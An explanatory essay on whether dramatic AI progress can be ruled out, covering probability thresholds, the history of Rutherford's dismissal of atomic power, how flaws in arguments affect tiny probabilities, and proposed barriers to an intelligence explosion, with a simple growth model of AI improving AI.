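# Can dramatic AI progress be ruled out? Reasoning about unlikely but high-impact jumps in capability

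## What does it mean to say that dramatic AI progress cannot be ruled out?

Researchers, companies and governments disagree about when artificial intelligence (AI) will change the world as much as the industrial revolution did, and some doubt that it ever will. AI with effects that large is called transformative AI, and a forecast of when it will arrive is called a timeline. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord suggests a few possible signs that it has arrived, such as AI having doubled the worldwide rate of technological progress or made half of all people permanently unemployable.

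Much of the disagreement about dramatic AI progress is over whether it is likely enough to plan for, which is a weaker claim than a forecast of when it will happen. Someone who expects transformative AI in the 2050s can still think it worth planning for the chance that it arrives within five years, or that AI packs several years of normal progress into a few months. People usually express this view by saying that dramatic AI progress "cannot be ruled out". Hardly anyone denies this, mostly because it means little until the speaker specifies which kind of dramatic progress they have in mind and how probable they think it is.

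### Early, fast and sudden

Dramatic AI progress could mean that transformative AI arrives early, that progress becomes very fast, or that one system leaps far above the trend. Any one of these can be true while the other two are false. The natural unit for a leap above the trend is years of progress at the earlier rate. If a model released in 2027 can do what the trend predicted for 2031, the jump is four years.

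METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) describes the clearest recent case of fast progress. METR is a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, let METR's researchers study internal data and interview staff. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR estimated the scores of Anthropic's models on an index of benchmarks had grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. That is roughly two years of progress in one. Yet human researchers still run the process, and neither of Ord's marks has appeared in the wider world.

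The finding covers only "well specified tasks", as KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* notes, and outsiders cannot fully check the estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Rapid progress now also does not guarantee dramatic progress later. The OECD working paper *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) points out that AI could advance rapidly until 2027 and then plateau.

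Transformative AI could arrive early even if progress does not accelerate. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the length of software tasks that AI completes 80% of the time at about 30 minutes of a human expert's work, doubling every seven months. At that pace, five doublings would take just under three years and bring the length to 16 hours, or two working days. If AI that can handle two-day tasks were enough to transform the economy, transformative AI would arrive before 2030 on a steady trend. Nobody knows whether it would be enough, but the arrival date depends on that threshold as much as on the pace of progress.

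A jump can also happen without a lasting change in the pace of progress. Bengio and colleagues note that a single skill can improve suddenly while overall performance improves steadily, and they cite how language models became sharply better at adding large numbers once users prompted them to work step by step. On a larger scale, the blogger thezvi observes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looks only at public models could argue that progress jumped once, with Anthropic's Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at the same rate. The unreleased models in METR's data undermine that reading. If the field jumps ahead by one year and then returns to its old pace, it stays one year ahead of the earlier trend, whereas if the pace doubles, it is one year ahead after one year and five years ahead after five.

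The claims do coincide in one scenario, an intelligence explosion, where fast progress would lead to early arrival. In this feedback loop, AI improves AI and cuts years of progress to months or less. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) is about this scenario, and its co-authors include the deep-learning pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) defines the software-driven form as one in which AI progress accelerates even with no growth in computing power or in the number of human researchers.

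METR's finding is evidence that the rate has doubled, but it doesn't establish such a loop, because the rate may not double again. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that naively extrapolating the finding leads to superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, within a year *if* the acceleration compounds. (Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.) *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* acknowledges that researchers have no agreed measure of how far AI has automated their own work.

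### A ladder of claims

Even when the kind of progress is specified, the claim that it "cannot be ruled out" could be strong or weak. It is compatible with almost any credence above zero, where a credence is the probability that a person gives to a claim.

In its weakest sense, "cannot be ruled out" means only that dramatic AI progress is logically possible. There is no contradiction in AI transforming the world by next Tuesday. This claim needs no evidence, and no plan follows from it. Sceptics who complain that the phrase is empty are usually responding to this sense, and they are right about it.

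Claiming that an event has a probability above 1% requires more. People must be able to describe the steps that lead from the present to the event, and no argument against that route can deserve 99% confidence. Hobbs and colleagues assemble material of this sort for their fastest scenario. AI systems already contribute to the algorithms that go into new AI systems, which supports the scenario. However, current models learn poorly on the job, limited computing power restricts experiments, and new ideas may become harder to find. Any of these serious objections might turn out to be decisive, but a person who puts the scenario below 1% has to be nearly sure that at least one of them will be.

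Putting the probability "above 10%" takes more than a possible route and a shortage of refutations. It takes positive evidence: a trend that points the right way, a measured effect, a record of similar events, or the judgement of forecasters with a good history. Bengio and colleagues describe a pilot study that asked for the probability that AI would soon compress six years of progress, as measured by the period from 2018 to 2024, into two. Specialists in AI forecasting gave a median of 20%. Superforecasters, who are generalists chosen for their skill at prediction, gave 8%. These estimates fall on opposite sides of 10%, and both are far above 1%. The superforecasters' estimate rose to 18% in scenarios where AI outperforms human researchers on month-long projects, so the two groups may differ partly because they expect different capabilities from AI.

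Calling an outcome "more likely than not" requires evidence that it is more probable than all the alternatives combined. For transformative AI within five years, that means having reason to think that the trend will hold, that no bottleneck (an input whose scarcity limits progress however plentiful the others are) will stop it, and that capable systems will change the world outside the laboratory in that time. An acceleration at one company, measured over one year, is not enough by itself to support all three claims.

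A person can say that dramatic AI progress cannot be ruled out without defending the strongest claim about its likelihood. Critics commonly make the mistake of treating an argument against a 50% probability, often a convincing one, as if it also refuted the claim of a 10% probability.

### One distribution, two descriptions

A probability distribution spreads a total of 100% over all the dates on which something might happen and the possibility that it never does. In the invented example below, a forecaster at the end of 2026 estimates when, if ever, AI will double the worldwide rate of technological progress.

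| Period | Chance of arrival in the period | Chance of arrival by its end |
|---|---|---|
| 2027–2029 | 10% | 10% |
| 2030–2031 | 10% | 20% |
| 2032–2036 | 18% | 38% |
| 2037–2041 | 12% | 50% |
| 2042–2056 | 22% | 72% |
| 2057–2086 | 18% | 90% |
| Later or never | 10% | – |

Her median, the date by which she thinks arrival is as likely as not, is the end of 2041. Her 80% interval runs from the end of 2029 to the end of 2086, which leaves a tail of 10% probability on either side. Arguments about whether early transformative AI can be ruled out concern the size of the early tail, and we can infer very little about that from the median.

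Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance that transformative AI will arrive within five years, by 2031, and her median date is 2041. Asked whether it will arrive within five years, she can truthfully answer "probably not" or "there is a 20% chance", because both answers describe the same distribution. Two people who shared this forecast could still argue if one emphasized the 2041 median and the other the 20% chance. Ord makes the same point about his own forecast, which has a median of 2038 and about a one-in-five chance within five years.

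A most likely year can also mislead. The forecaster's two most likely years are 2030 and 2031, at 5% each, yet she thinks there is an 80% chance that both will pass without the event. If they do, that will not show that she was wrong. She will delete the first two rows and rescale the rest, raising the chance for 2032–2036 from 18% to 22.5% (18 divided by the remaining 80).

She may have started from a base rate, the frequency of events of a given kind in the past. Suppose she collected fifty technologies whose backers had promised to transform the world within five years, and found that two had done so, a rate of 4%. She then raised her estimate to 20% because of evidence specific to AI, such as the acceleration at Anthropic. Critics can argue that she chose the wrong fifty cases or that she moved too far from the base rate.

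Whether she may leave a 20% chance out of her planning depends on the stakes. The expected value of a choice is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose a ministry can spend 1 million on preparations that save 20 million if transformative AI arrives by the end of 2031, and nothing otherwise. At her credence of 20%, the expected value is 0.20 × 20 − 1, a gain of 3 million. At a credence of 1%, it is 0.01 × 20 − 1, a loss of 0.8 million. The break-even point is 5%, so for this decision, ruling out early arrival means giving it a credence below 5%. If the preparations saved 200 million, the break-even point would fall to 0.5%.

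### What the phrase leaves blank

When someone says that dramatic progress can or cannot be ruled out, the first thing to ask is therefore what probability threshold they are using, such as the ministry's 5%. Without a stated threshold, two people who assign dramatic progress the same probability may disagree about whether it can be ruled out because they are considering different plans. The same ambiguity arises when AI companies report that tests "could not rule out" a dangerous ability in a new model.

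The date matters just as much. In the invented distribution, transformative AI has a 10% chance of arriving by the end of 2029 and a 90% chance by the end of 2086, so someone who says it cannot be ruled out but gives no date has said almost nothing.

Forecasts of AI progress depend heavily on how the milestone is defined. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) compares two answers from a single large survey of AI researchers. The median forecast for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047. For the full automation of labour, which also requires employers to put the machines to work, it was 2116, 69 years later. Framing a question about the same event differently can shift the answer by another ten to fifteen years.

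Anthropic's safety policy gives a testable definition of dramatically accelerated progress. According to Cotra, capabilities must improve at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and the automation of research, as opposed to extra computing power, must be a plausible cause. There is still room for dispute about borderline cases. Cotra thinks the company has already met this definition, while Anthropic has written that it "may imminently meet" it.

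The claim that dramatic AI progress cannot be ruled out might mean that there is at least a 10% chance that AI doubles the worldwide rate of technological progress before the end of 2031, which is specific enough for people to disagree with.

### The official version

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* contains the best-known official statement of the claim. Bengio and colleagues write that between now and 2030, progress could plausibly slow or plateau, continue at current rates, or "accelerate dramatically", for example if AI begins to speed up AI research. The report is part of a series that governments initiated at the 2023 Bletchley Park summit. Over 100 experts contributed to it, and more than 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of its advisory panel.

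The sentence is about the rate of AI progress up to 2030. Bengio and colleagues also name a mechanism, so they are claiming more than logical possibility. To illustrate the fast end of the range, they use a scenario from Hobbs and colleagues in which AI matches or surpasses humans at cognitive tasks and pursues broad goals on its own, though robots still lag. This scenario describes capability, and it could come true without transformative AI by 2030. Bengio and colleagues note that medical AI with human-level accuracy in research settings often needs three to five more years to reach widespread use.

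Calling dramatic AI progress "plausible" doesn't specify how likely it is, so a reader who puts the chance at 2% and one who puts it at 40% could both agree. Hobbs and colleagues deliberately assign no probabilities. They conclude only that the evidence is "insufficient to discount any of the scenarios", which applies to a plateau as much as to an acceleration. This doesn't make the scenarios equally likely, and the experts they consulted mostly expected something in the middle. Similarly, *AI Scenarios 2030*, from the British government's science office (GO-Science), describes its scenarios as "not predictions".

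One argument for not giving a probability is that defence planners, according to Sarma and colleagues, prepare for plausible and consequential contingencies without waiting for agreement on the odds. This is reasonable up to a point, but planners have limited time and can imagine any number of disasters, so they must be using some minimum probability for "plausible", even if nobody writes it down.

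It is also hard to say who is committed to this claim. According to its disclaimer, the *International AI Safety Report* does not necessarily represent the views of its chair, its writers or the governments behind it. The OECD paper does not provide independent confirmation, because seven of the nine experts whom Hobbs and colleagues interviewed also served the *International AI Safety Report* as chair or senior advisers. The scenarios use information up to October 2025, the month from which METR dates the acceleration at Anthropic. Their range may still be right, but there is now more evidence for its fast end than there was when the scenarios were written.

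## How certain can an argument make us that something will not happen?

To rule out dramatic AI progress, a person needs a reason to put its probability below the threshold they use for planning. That reason is usually an argument that there is no way to achieve such progress. Physicists in the 1930s had a good argument of this kind against atomic power, but it lasted nine years.

### Moonshine

On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the time, told the British Association for the Advancement of Science that anyone who hoped to get power from transforming atoms was "talking moonshine". It isn't clear how broadly he meant this. He was discussing one method, bombarding atoms with protons, according to the report from *The Times* reproduced in the physics blog post *Advent calendar #23* (2011). *Nature* left out that context and called all such hopes "the merest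 moonshine". Badash, Hodes and Tiddens (1986), in *Nuclear Fission*, quote a third version, in which he spoke only of "the means at present at our disposal" and "our present knowledge".

Rutherford was right about the methods available in 1933. His colleagues John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton had split lithium nuclei with protons, and each split released about 17 million electronvolts, far more energy than the proton had carried. But only about one proton in 100 million hit a nucleus, according to Badash and colleagues. If each proton carried a million electronvolts, the experimenters put in roughly six million times as much energy as they got out. Europhysics News (2011) points out that his claim holds for single reactions, and that it took a chain reaction to get past this limit.

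Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist newly arrived in London, thought of the chain reaction after reading about the speech in the newspapers. Szilard (1968), in *Reminiscences*, recalls that the idea came to him as he crossed Southampton Row. If a neutron could split an atom of some element, and the atom then gave off two neutrons, a large enough lump of that element would keep the reaction going. Neutrons have no electric charge, so nuclei don't repel them, and the reaction would supply its own neutrons, so nobody would have to spend energy accelerating them. Popular accounts date the idea to the morning after the speech, but Szilard gives no exact day, and the BBC's *A Point of View* notes that he told the story twice with slightly different details. He had applied for a patent by the spring of 1934.

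Leo Szilard did not know which element would sustain a nuclear chain reaction. He suspected beryllium because the published mass of helium was wrong, but beryllium turned out to be useless. In December 1938 Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found barium in uranium they had bombarded with neutrons, and Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch worked out that the uranium atoms had split. Four years later a team in Chicago ran the first self-sustaining chain reaction.

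Rutherford may have played down atomic energy on purpose. The historian John Jenkin, whom *Advent calendar #23* cites, argues that he did so because he dreaded the weapon it could become. But other physicists were just as pessimistic. Badash and colleagues report that Niels Bohr said in 1936 that practical atomic energy seemed more remote the more physicists learned about nuclear reactions. The Soviet theorist Lev Landau was more careful, saying in 1934 that charged particles looked hopeless but that a neutron reaction which released further neutrons would solve the problem.

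### Impossibility claims that held up

The French Royal Academy of Sciences had better luck with its dismissals. In 1775 it banned circle-squaring, the attempt to construct a square with the same area as a given circle using only a compass and a straightedge (Jacob, 2005, *The Banning of Circle Squaring by the French Royal Academy*). Ferdinand von Lindemann proved in 1882 that this is impossible. The academy also declared perpetual motion impossible (Pittsburgh Leader, *Perpetual Motion Discredited*), and nobody has built a perpetual-motion machine since.

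These claims cover methods that nobody has thought of yet. Lindemann's proof applies to every possible construction, so it can fail only if it contains a mistake. The conservation of energy applies to every machine, whatever its design, so any perpetual-motion machine would have to violate it. It is a physical theory and could be wrong, but physicists and engineers have relied on it in many other settings.

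Atomic power violated no known law. Physicists already knew that atoms held enormous amounts of energy, and they had shown only that the ways they knew of releasing it did not work. An argument like that fails if it leaves out a route that works, and theirs left out the chain reaction. Someone who wants to rule out fast AI progress as confidently as the academy ruled out perpetual motion needs a law that every route to such progress would break.

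### When the argument itself may be wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, put this weakness into a formula. (The first of them is the Toby Ord of *Broad Timelines*.) When an expert calculates that some event X has a one-in-a-billion chance, that figure assumes that the calculation is right. If A is the expert's argument, the probability of X is really

P(X) = P(X given A sound) × P(A sound) + P(X given A flawed) × P(A flawed)

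Suppose an argument puts the chance of X at one in a million, but there is a 5% chance that the argument is flawed, in which case X has a 10% chance of happening. The chance that the argument is sound and X happens is 0.95 × 0.000001, or just under one in a million. The chance that the argument is flawed and X happens is 0.05 × 0.10, or 0.5%. The total is about 0.5%, roughly 5,000 times the original figure. It would still be about 0.5% if the argument had put X at one in a trillion.

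A flaw in the argument against X does not make X likely. The 10% is the credence a person would have in X after learning that the argument was no good, based on everything else they knew.

The formula also shows how reliable a sceptic's argument about AI has to be. Suppose her argument implies a 0.1% chance of transformative AI by the end of 2031, and without it she would say 20%, like the forecaster in the previous section. If the argument has a 20% chance of being flawed, her overall probability is just over 4%. This is below the 5% break-even point for the ministry in that section, so her argument is reliable enough to rule out early arrival for the ministry's purposes. If the break-even point were 0.5%, the chance of a flaw could be no more than about 2%.

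### How often scientific arguments fail

Ord and colleagues divide an argument into its theory, its model and its calculations, any of which can be wrong. Lord Kelvin used the Earth's heat to estimate its age at 20 to 40 million years, but his theory was wrong because nobody yet knew that radioactive decay warms the planet. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test had the right theory, but their model left out reactions involving lithium-7, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted four to eight. A calculation error destroyed a Mars probe in 1999, when one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

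The evidence on how often this happens is patchier. Journals in a large biomedical database had retracted about six papers in every 100,000, but a statistical model implies that the rate would be between one in 1,000 and one in 100 if all journals received as much scrutiny as the top ones. About 11% of the statistical results checked in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* contained errors. In hospitals, where a mistake can kill, 1–2% of drug administrations involved a wrong dose. Ord and colleagues conclude that a one-in-1,000 chance of error per simple calculation is not unreasonable.

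These figures make it hard to believe that a single published argument has less than a one-in-1,000 chance of a serious flaw, which is enough to undermine a bare estimate of one in a billion. But they don't measure how often an argument's conclusion is wrong. Most of the 11% were rounding and transcription errors, which often don't change the conclusion, while retractions miss many serious flaws. The data are also from 2008 or earlier and mostly from medicine. For arguments about future technology, a 5% or 20% chance of a serious flaw seems more realistic, but that is a judgement, since nobody has measured the rate.

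We can't estimate the missing failure rate from famous failures, because people remember them for having failed. Badash and colleagues recount that in January 1933, remarks by the president of MIT about particle accelerators led to the headline "Science Now Ready to Harness Vast Force". Atomic power never came from accelerators, and hardly anyone retells that story.

### The safety of the Large Hadron Collider

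Ord and colleagues tested their argument on the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), a particle accelerator near Geneva that was about to start operating. Some people feared that it would create a black hole that would destroy the Earth.

An older American collider, the RHIC, had raised a similar fear, that its collisions might produce "strange matter", a hypothetical substance that could convert the whole planet into more of itself. Physicists replied that cosmic rays cause violent collisions throughout the universe and the stars are still there. Their calculation from this evidence took about 30 steps and put the risk below two in a billion per year. If each step had a one-in-10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the risk they had calculated.

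The RHIC had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a flaw in the argument that the Earth's survival showed the collider was safe. Observers would find themselves on a planet that had survived even in a universe where planets were often destroyed, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. When they corrected for this, the risk came out below one in a trillion per year, lower than before, so the argument's conclusion still held.

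Rutherford once reassured a friend with a similar argument, writing that if runaway atomic disintegration were feasible, "it should have happened long ago on this ancient planet". Its absence in nature is weak evidence about what people can do with refined materials in arrangements that nature doesn't produce. The cosmic-ray argument is much stronger, because many natural collisions are more energetic than any in a collider.

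The physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano gave three arguments that the LHC was safe, each meant to hold if the previous one failed. They first argued that any tiny black holes it made would evaporate almost at once. If they didn't, they would probably keep an electric charge, and cosmic rays would then already have left dangerous ones trapped in the Earth. If that argument failed too, any black hole able to consume the Earth quickly would also have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. Giddings and Mangano published no probability, but *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano mentioned one of less than 10⁻⁴⁰ in a talk.

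Ord and colleagues praised the layered safety case but thought it incomplete. Suppose people would tolerate at most 1,000 expected deaths from the collider (the probability of disaster multiplied by the 6.5 billion people then alive). Even if the safety case had only a one-in-10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%, and nobody had argued for a number that low. The LHC has since run for years without harm, but this doesn't settle who was right, because a risk of one in ten million would almost certainly have had the same result as a risk of 10⁻⁴⁰.

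Combining arguments reduces the risk of error most when the arguments fail independently. Two independent arguments, each with a 5% chance of a flaw, have only a 0.25% chance of both being flawed. Arguments that share an assumption reduce the risk much less. In 1933 the *New York Herald Tribune* found three American scientists who agreed with Rutherford, but they added little to his case because their agreement was about the same technical limits.

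### Cromwell's rule and the price of a small number

Cromwell's rule forbids giving a probability of exactly 0 or 1 to a claim that logic alone does not settle. The statistician Dennis Lindley named it after Oliver Cromwell, who in 1650 begged the Church of Scotland to consider that it might be mistaken. Under Bayes' theorem, new evidence multiplies the odds on a claim by a factor that measures the strength of that evidence. Zero multiplied by anything is zero, so someone who started at zero could never change their mind.

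The rule permits any probability above zero, even one in a trillion, so it supports only the weakest sense of "cannot be ruled out". But lower probabilities require stronger evidence. A probability of 1% is odds of 1 to 99, and 0.01% is odds of 1 to 9,999, so going from 1% to 0.01% takes evidence that is 101 times as probable if the claim is false as if it is true. This is 6.7 bits on a logarithmic scale, where each bit doubles that ratio and the strengths of independent pieces of evidence add up.

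Going from 90% to 10% changes the odds by a factor of only 81, or 6.3 bits. A commenter in the forum thread *How can one rationally have very high or very low probabilities* finds it odd that a climb from 0.01% to 1% should need more evidence than one from 10% to 90%. It seems odd because we tend to compare percentage points, and a move between 0.01% and 1% is less than one point.

A single argument can rarely reduce the probability of something from 1% to 0.01%. Suppose that when something is going to happen, people still produce a convincing argument against it 5% of the time. Hearing such an argument can then lower the odds by a factor of at most 20, which takes 1% down to about 0.05%. Getting to 0.01% requires either several independent arguments or a kind of argument that misleads people in less than 1% of such cases.

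### The case for very low credences

People nevertheless assign very low probabilities all the time, and they are usually right to. Ord and colleagues concede that nobody could run a lottery if nobody could judge probabilities below one in a million. The probabilities of incompatible outcomes can add up to at most 100%, so at most a hundred outcomes can have 1% each, and most specific scenarios must have far less. Twenty incompatible scenarios have an average probability of at most 5%, so it can't be true in general that any estimate outside the range from 10% to 90% is overconfident in a young field, as the person who started the forum thread suspects.

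*On the Reasonableness of Low Probabilities in Scaled Systems* argues against giving every unprecedented disaster at least a 1% chance. The probability that 20 fair coins all land heads is below one in a million, and for 40 coins it is below one in a trillion. The probability of a prediction with many steps shrinks in the same way. If it has ten steps, and each has a 50% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the whole prediction has a probability of about 0.1%. The essay adds that outcomes in many large systems, even complicated ones, have probabilities close to 0 or 1 except in a narrow range of conditions, and that every past industrial revolution slowed down long before producing anything like superintelligence.

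Adjusting for model uncertainty can also lead to absurd results. If it raised the probability of every feared disaster to 0.5%, a thousand mutually exclusive disasters would have a total probability of 500%.

This is a strong case against a universal minimum, but a weaker one for a very low credence in dramatic AI progress. The coin figures assume that the coins are fair. If there is a one-in-1,000 chance that they all have two heads, the probability of 40 heads is at least one in 1,000, about a billion times the original figure. A large system may well have a probability near 0 or 1, but a person who doesn't know which should have a credence in between. Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, has made a similar reply. The essay rejects it on the grounds that a well-evidenced pattern should stand until there is contrary evidence or a flaw is found in the method. But the historical pattern is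 too short to be well evidenced. Even if one industrial revolution in ten led to runaway progress, there would be a 35% chance of seeing ten in a row that did not.

Dramatic AI progress could also happen in many different ways. A reader who replied to the essay gives each specific story of AI disaster a low probability but still gets a noticeable total by adding them up. Thirty incompatible stories at 0.5% each come to 15%. The same reader wonders whether those small probabilities are based on real reasons or only on a reluctance to write down zero, in which case the 15% would have no basis either.

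### What stops the argument from proving too much

Ord and colleagues consider the objection that their reasoning would prohibit everything, since nobody can prove that even dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. They answer that no plausible mechanism connects the two, so *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to cause the disaster. How much a possible flaw in an argument matters depends on the probability of X given that the argument is flawed, which varies enormously from case to case. The figures below are invented.

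| Claim | Probability if the argument is sound | Chance of a flaw | Probability if the argument is flawed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A particular lottery ticket wins | 1 in 10 million | 1% | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 10 million |
| An inventor's perpetual-motion machine works | 0 | 0.1% | 1 in a million | 1 in a billion |
| Atomic power arrives within 20 years, judged in 1933 | 0.1% | 30% | 20% | 6% |

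The lottery might be rigged, but the ticket holder has no reason to think it is rigged in her favour. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* quotes the physicist Lisa Randall's remark that a low risk estimate is "meaningless" if its assumptions are much more uncertain, but the lottery example shows that this is too strong. Similarly, even if the conservation of energy had an exception, this particular inventor probably would not have found it.

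Atomic power is different because some evidence for it did not depend on Rutherford being wrong. Physicists had measured the energy inside atoms, and in 1932 James Chadwick had discovered a particle that could enter a nucleus without being repelled. The 20% figure partly reflects hindsight, but this evidence was available in 1933. For AI, the corresponding evidence includes METR's finding of faster progress at Anthropic and the forecasters' estimates. A sceptic who assigns a very low total probability has to explain why this evidence would count for so little if her argument failed.

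A forecaster may be able to rule out a dramatic jump in AI capability, but a formula that accounts for possible flaws in her argument won't settle the matter. Ord and colleagues admit that in the case of the Large Hadron Collider, hardly anyone knew what probability to assign to disaster if the safety argument was flawed. Two people can agree about every argument and still reach estimates that differ by a factor of a thousand because they disagree about that one number.

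They also account for the chance that their own reasoning is flawed. In their main example, they raise a report's estimate from one in a billion to one in a million. Even if there is a 90% chance that this revision is wrong, the resulting estimate is still about one in ten million, a hundred times the report's figure.

Doubt about arguments also counts against people who are sure that dramatic progress is coming. A 5% chance of a flaw in their reasoning rules out 99.9% confidence, unless they would be nearly as confident without that reasoning. The same doubt makes little difference to less extreme estimates. If a forecaster's model gives an 8% chance of dramatic AI progress and has a 5% chance of being flawed, her overall estimate must be between 7.6% and 12.6%, whatever she would believe without the model.

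## Is there a known barrier to very fast AI progress?

No known law of nature forbids very fast AI progress the way conservation of energy forbids perpetual motion. Sceptics argue that progress could be limited by shortages of computing power, electricity, data, time for experiments or new ideas, or because today's methods lack some necessary ingredient. Google DeepMind's *From AGI to ASI* (2026) reviews such obstacles between human-level AI and superintelligence and treats them as frictions that slow progress but don't necessarily stop it.

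A sceptic who cites a friction to rule out fast progress has to show that it will take effect within the period in question and that developers can't get round it in time. For example, an electricity shortage in 2033 wouldn't prevent transformative AI from arriving by 2031.

### Computing power, electricity and data

AI models have improved partly because developers have trained each generation with far more computing power than the last, and partly because they have found software methods that reach the same performance with less computing power. The time it takes to build data centres limits how fast computing power can grow, but that rules out a sudden acceleration in capabilities only if better software can't make up the difference.

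*Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (Sevilla et al., 2024) examined how far power, chip production, data and delays in moving information between chips would limit the growth of training runs. It estimated that by 2030 a company could probably carry out a run about 10,000 times as large as GPT-4's, with power and chips as the tightest constraints. If that estimate is ten times too high, a run 1,000 times as large would still be possible. A power shortage would also leave companies with their existing computing power, so it could not halt software research by itself.

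Developers have already used much of the good text on the internet, but this isn't a barrier by itself because they also train models by having them attempt tasks with checkable answers, such as programming and mathematics, and rewarding the attempts that succeed. Data is scarcer for skills whose results are hard to grade or take months to appear, such as running a company. A lack of data could therefore slow AI's effect on the wider economy without much slowing the automation of AI research. To rule out both a rapid economic effect and rapid automation of AI research, a sceptic would need evidence that skills learned on checkable tasks don't carry over to other tasks and that nobody can collect the missing data quickly.

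Experiments take time as well as computing power. A large training run lasts weeks or months, and even a brilliant researcher has to wait for the result. If every advance needed its own three-month run, and each run depended on the one before, there could be only four advances a year, though each could still be large. Researchers also learn a lot from small, quick experiments run side by side, so waiting time is a barrier only if small experiments are a poor guide to what works in large ones.

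### Thorstad's case against the singularity

The philosopher David Thorstad makes the most developed argument for diminishing returns in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024). He gives several reasons to doubt that self-improving AI will become more intelligent at an accelerating rate for long enough to leave humans far behind, a claim he considers extraordinary and in need of strong evidence.

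One proposed barrier is that ideas get harder to find. Keeping up the historical growth in the number of transistors on a chip took about 18 times as many researchers in the 2010s as in the early 1970s. Thorstad also argues that a process can go no faster than its slowest essential part, and that physical limits eventually stop any trend. For example, transistors can't be smaller than atoms. Finally, exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in areas such as chess and Go.

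The transistor example is weaker evidence for his conclusion than it looks. Over about four decades, the number of transistors on a chip doubled roughly 20 times, while research effort grew about 18-fold, or just over four doublings. Each doubling of effort therefore brought nearly five doublings of the transistor count. Ideas did get harder to find, but the returns to research were still very high. The speed of AI progress depends on how the growing difficulty compares with the growing effort.

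The chess example doesn't rule out dramatic progress either, at least if we measure progress by how many years it would have taken at the earlier rate. Suppose each tenfold increase in computing power adds the same number of rating points. A developer who achieves two such increases in the time one used to take will gain points twice as fast as before, because the earlier rate already reflects the diminishing returns.

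Thorstad's arguments are strongest against the claim he set out to refute, that growth will continue until AI is vastly more intelligent than any human, because such growth would have to get past every limit on the way. They are weaker against the claim that five years of progress could happen in one, which requires only that no limit interferes during that year.

### A missing ingredient

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, argues that large language models will never reach human-level intelligence. He thinks they lack a model of the physical world, lasting memory and the ability to plan, and that more training on text won't supply these.

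If LeCun is right, companies that only enlarge their current models will stall short of human ability. But he expects other methods to succeed and is working on them. To rule out fast progress, he would have to show that the important tasks require the missing ingredient and that nobody will find it within the period. Atomic power also lacked an ingredient in 1933, an element that would sustain a chain reaction. Hahn and Strassmann found the crucial evidence five years later.

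Language models could also help find a missing ingredient. Much of AI research consists of writing code and running experiments, and a model might do this well without understanding the physical world as a person does. A sceptic who argues that progress will be slow because AI lacks some ingredient therefore has to explain why AI without it could not speed up finding it.

### A simple model of the feedback loop

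Whether AI can speed up its own development depends on two opposing effects. Better AI adds to the research effort, while each improvement makes the next one harder to find. Let A stand for the quality of AI software and E for research effort. A standard model from the economics of growth then gives

growth rate of A = constant × E^a × A^(−b)

Here a is the return to added research effort and b is the rate at which ideas get harder to find. If AI does all the research, E rises in proportion to A, and the growth rate becomes proportional to A^(a−b). Progress then accelerates if a is larger than b, that is, if r = a/b exceeds 1. Over the long run, r is also the number of times software quality doubles for each doubling of research effort.

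Suppose b is 0.5 and the first doubling of software quality takes four months. Ten doublings, which multiply quality by 1,024, then take the following times.

| a | r | Time for ten doublings, as a multiple of the first | Time if the first takes four months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.2 | 7.5 | 2.5 years |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 10 | 3.3 years |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 13.9 | 4.6 years |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 30 | 10 years |
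| 0 | 0 | 75 | 25 years |

When a is 0.6, each doubling takes 7% less time than the last, and the tenth takes just over two months. When a is 0.4, each doubling takes 7% more time than the last, and the tenth takes about seven and a half months. The bottom row also applies to a human research team of constant size that gets no help from its own software.

In the long run, whether r is above or below 1 decides between runaway growth and a gradual slowdown, so people arguing about intelligence explosions concentrate on it. But it makes surprisingly little difference over ten doublings. An r of 0.8 would rule out an intelligence explosion, yet software could still become a thousand times better in under five years. In this example, that improvement would take more than five years if r were just below 0.76. Unless something outside the model intervened, r would have to be about 0.4 for it to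 take more than ten.

At r = 1.2, the doubling times get shorter so quickly that the model predicts infinite quality in just under five years. That is impossible, so returns must fall at some point, but the model does not show when. It also assumes that AI has taken over all the research, which has not happened.

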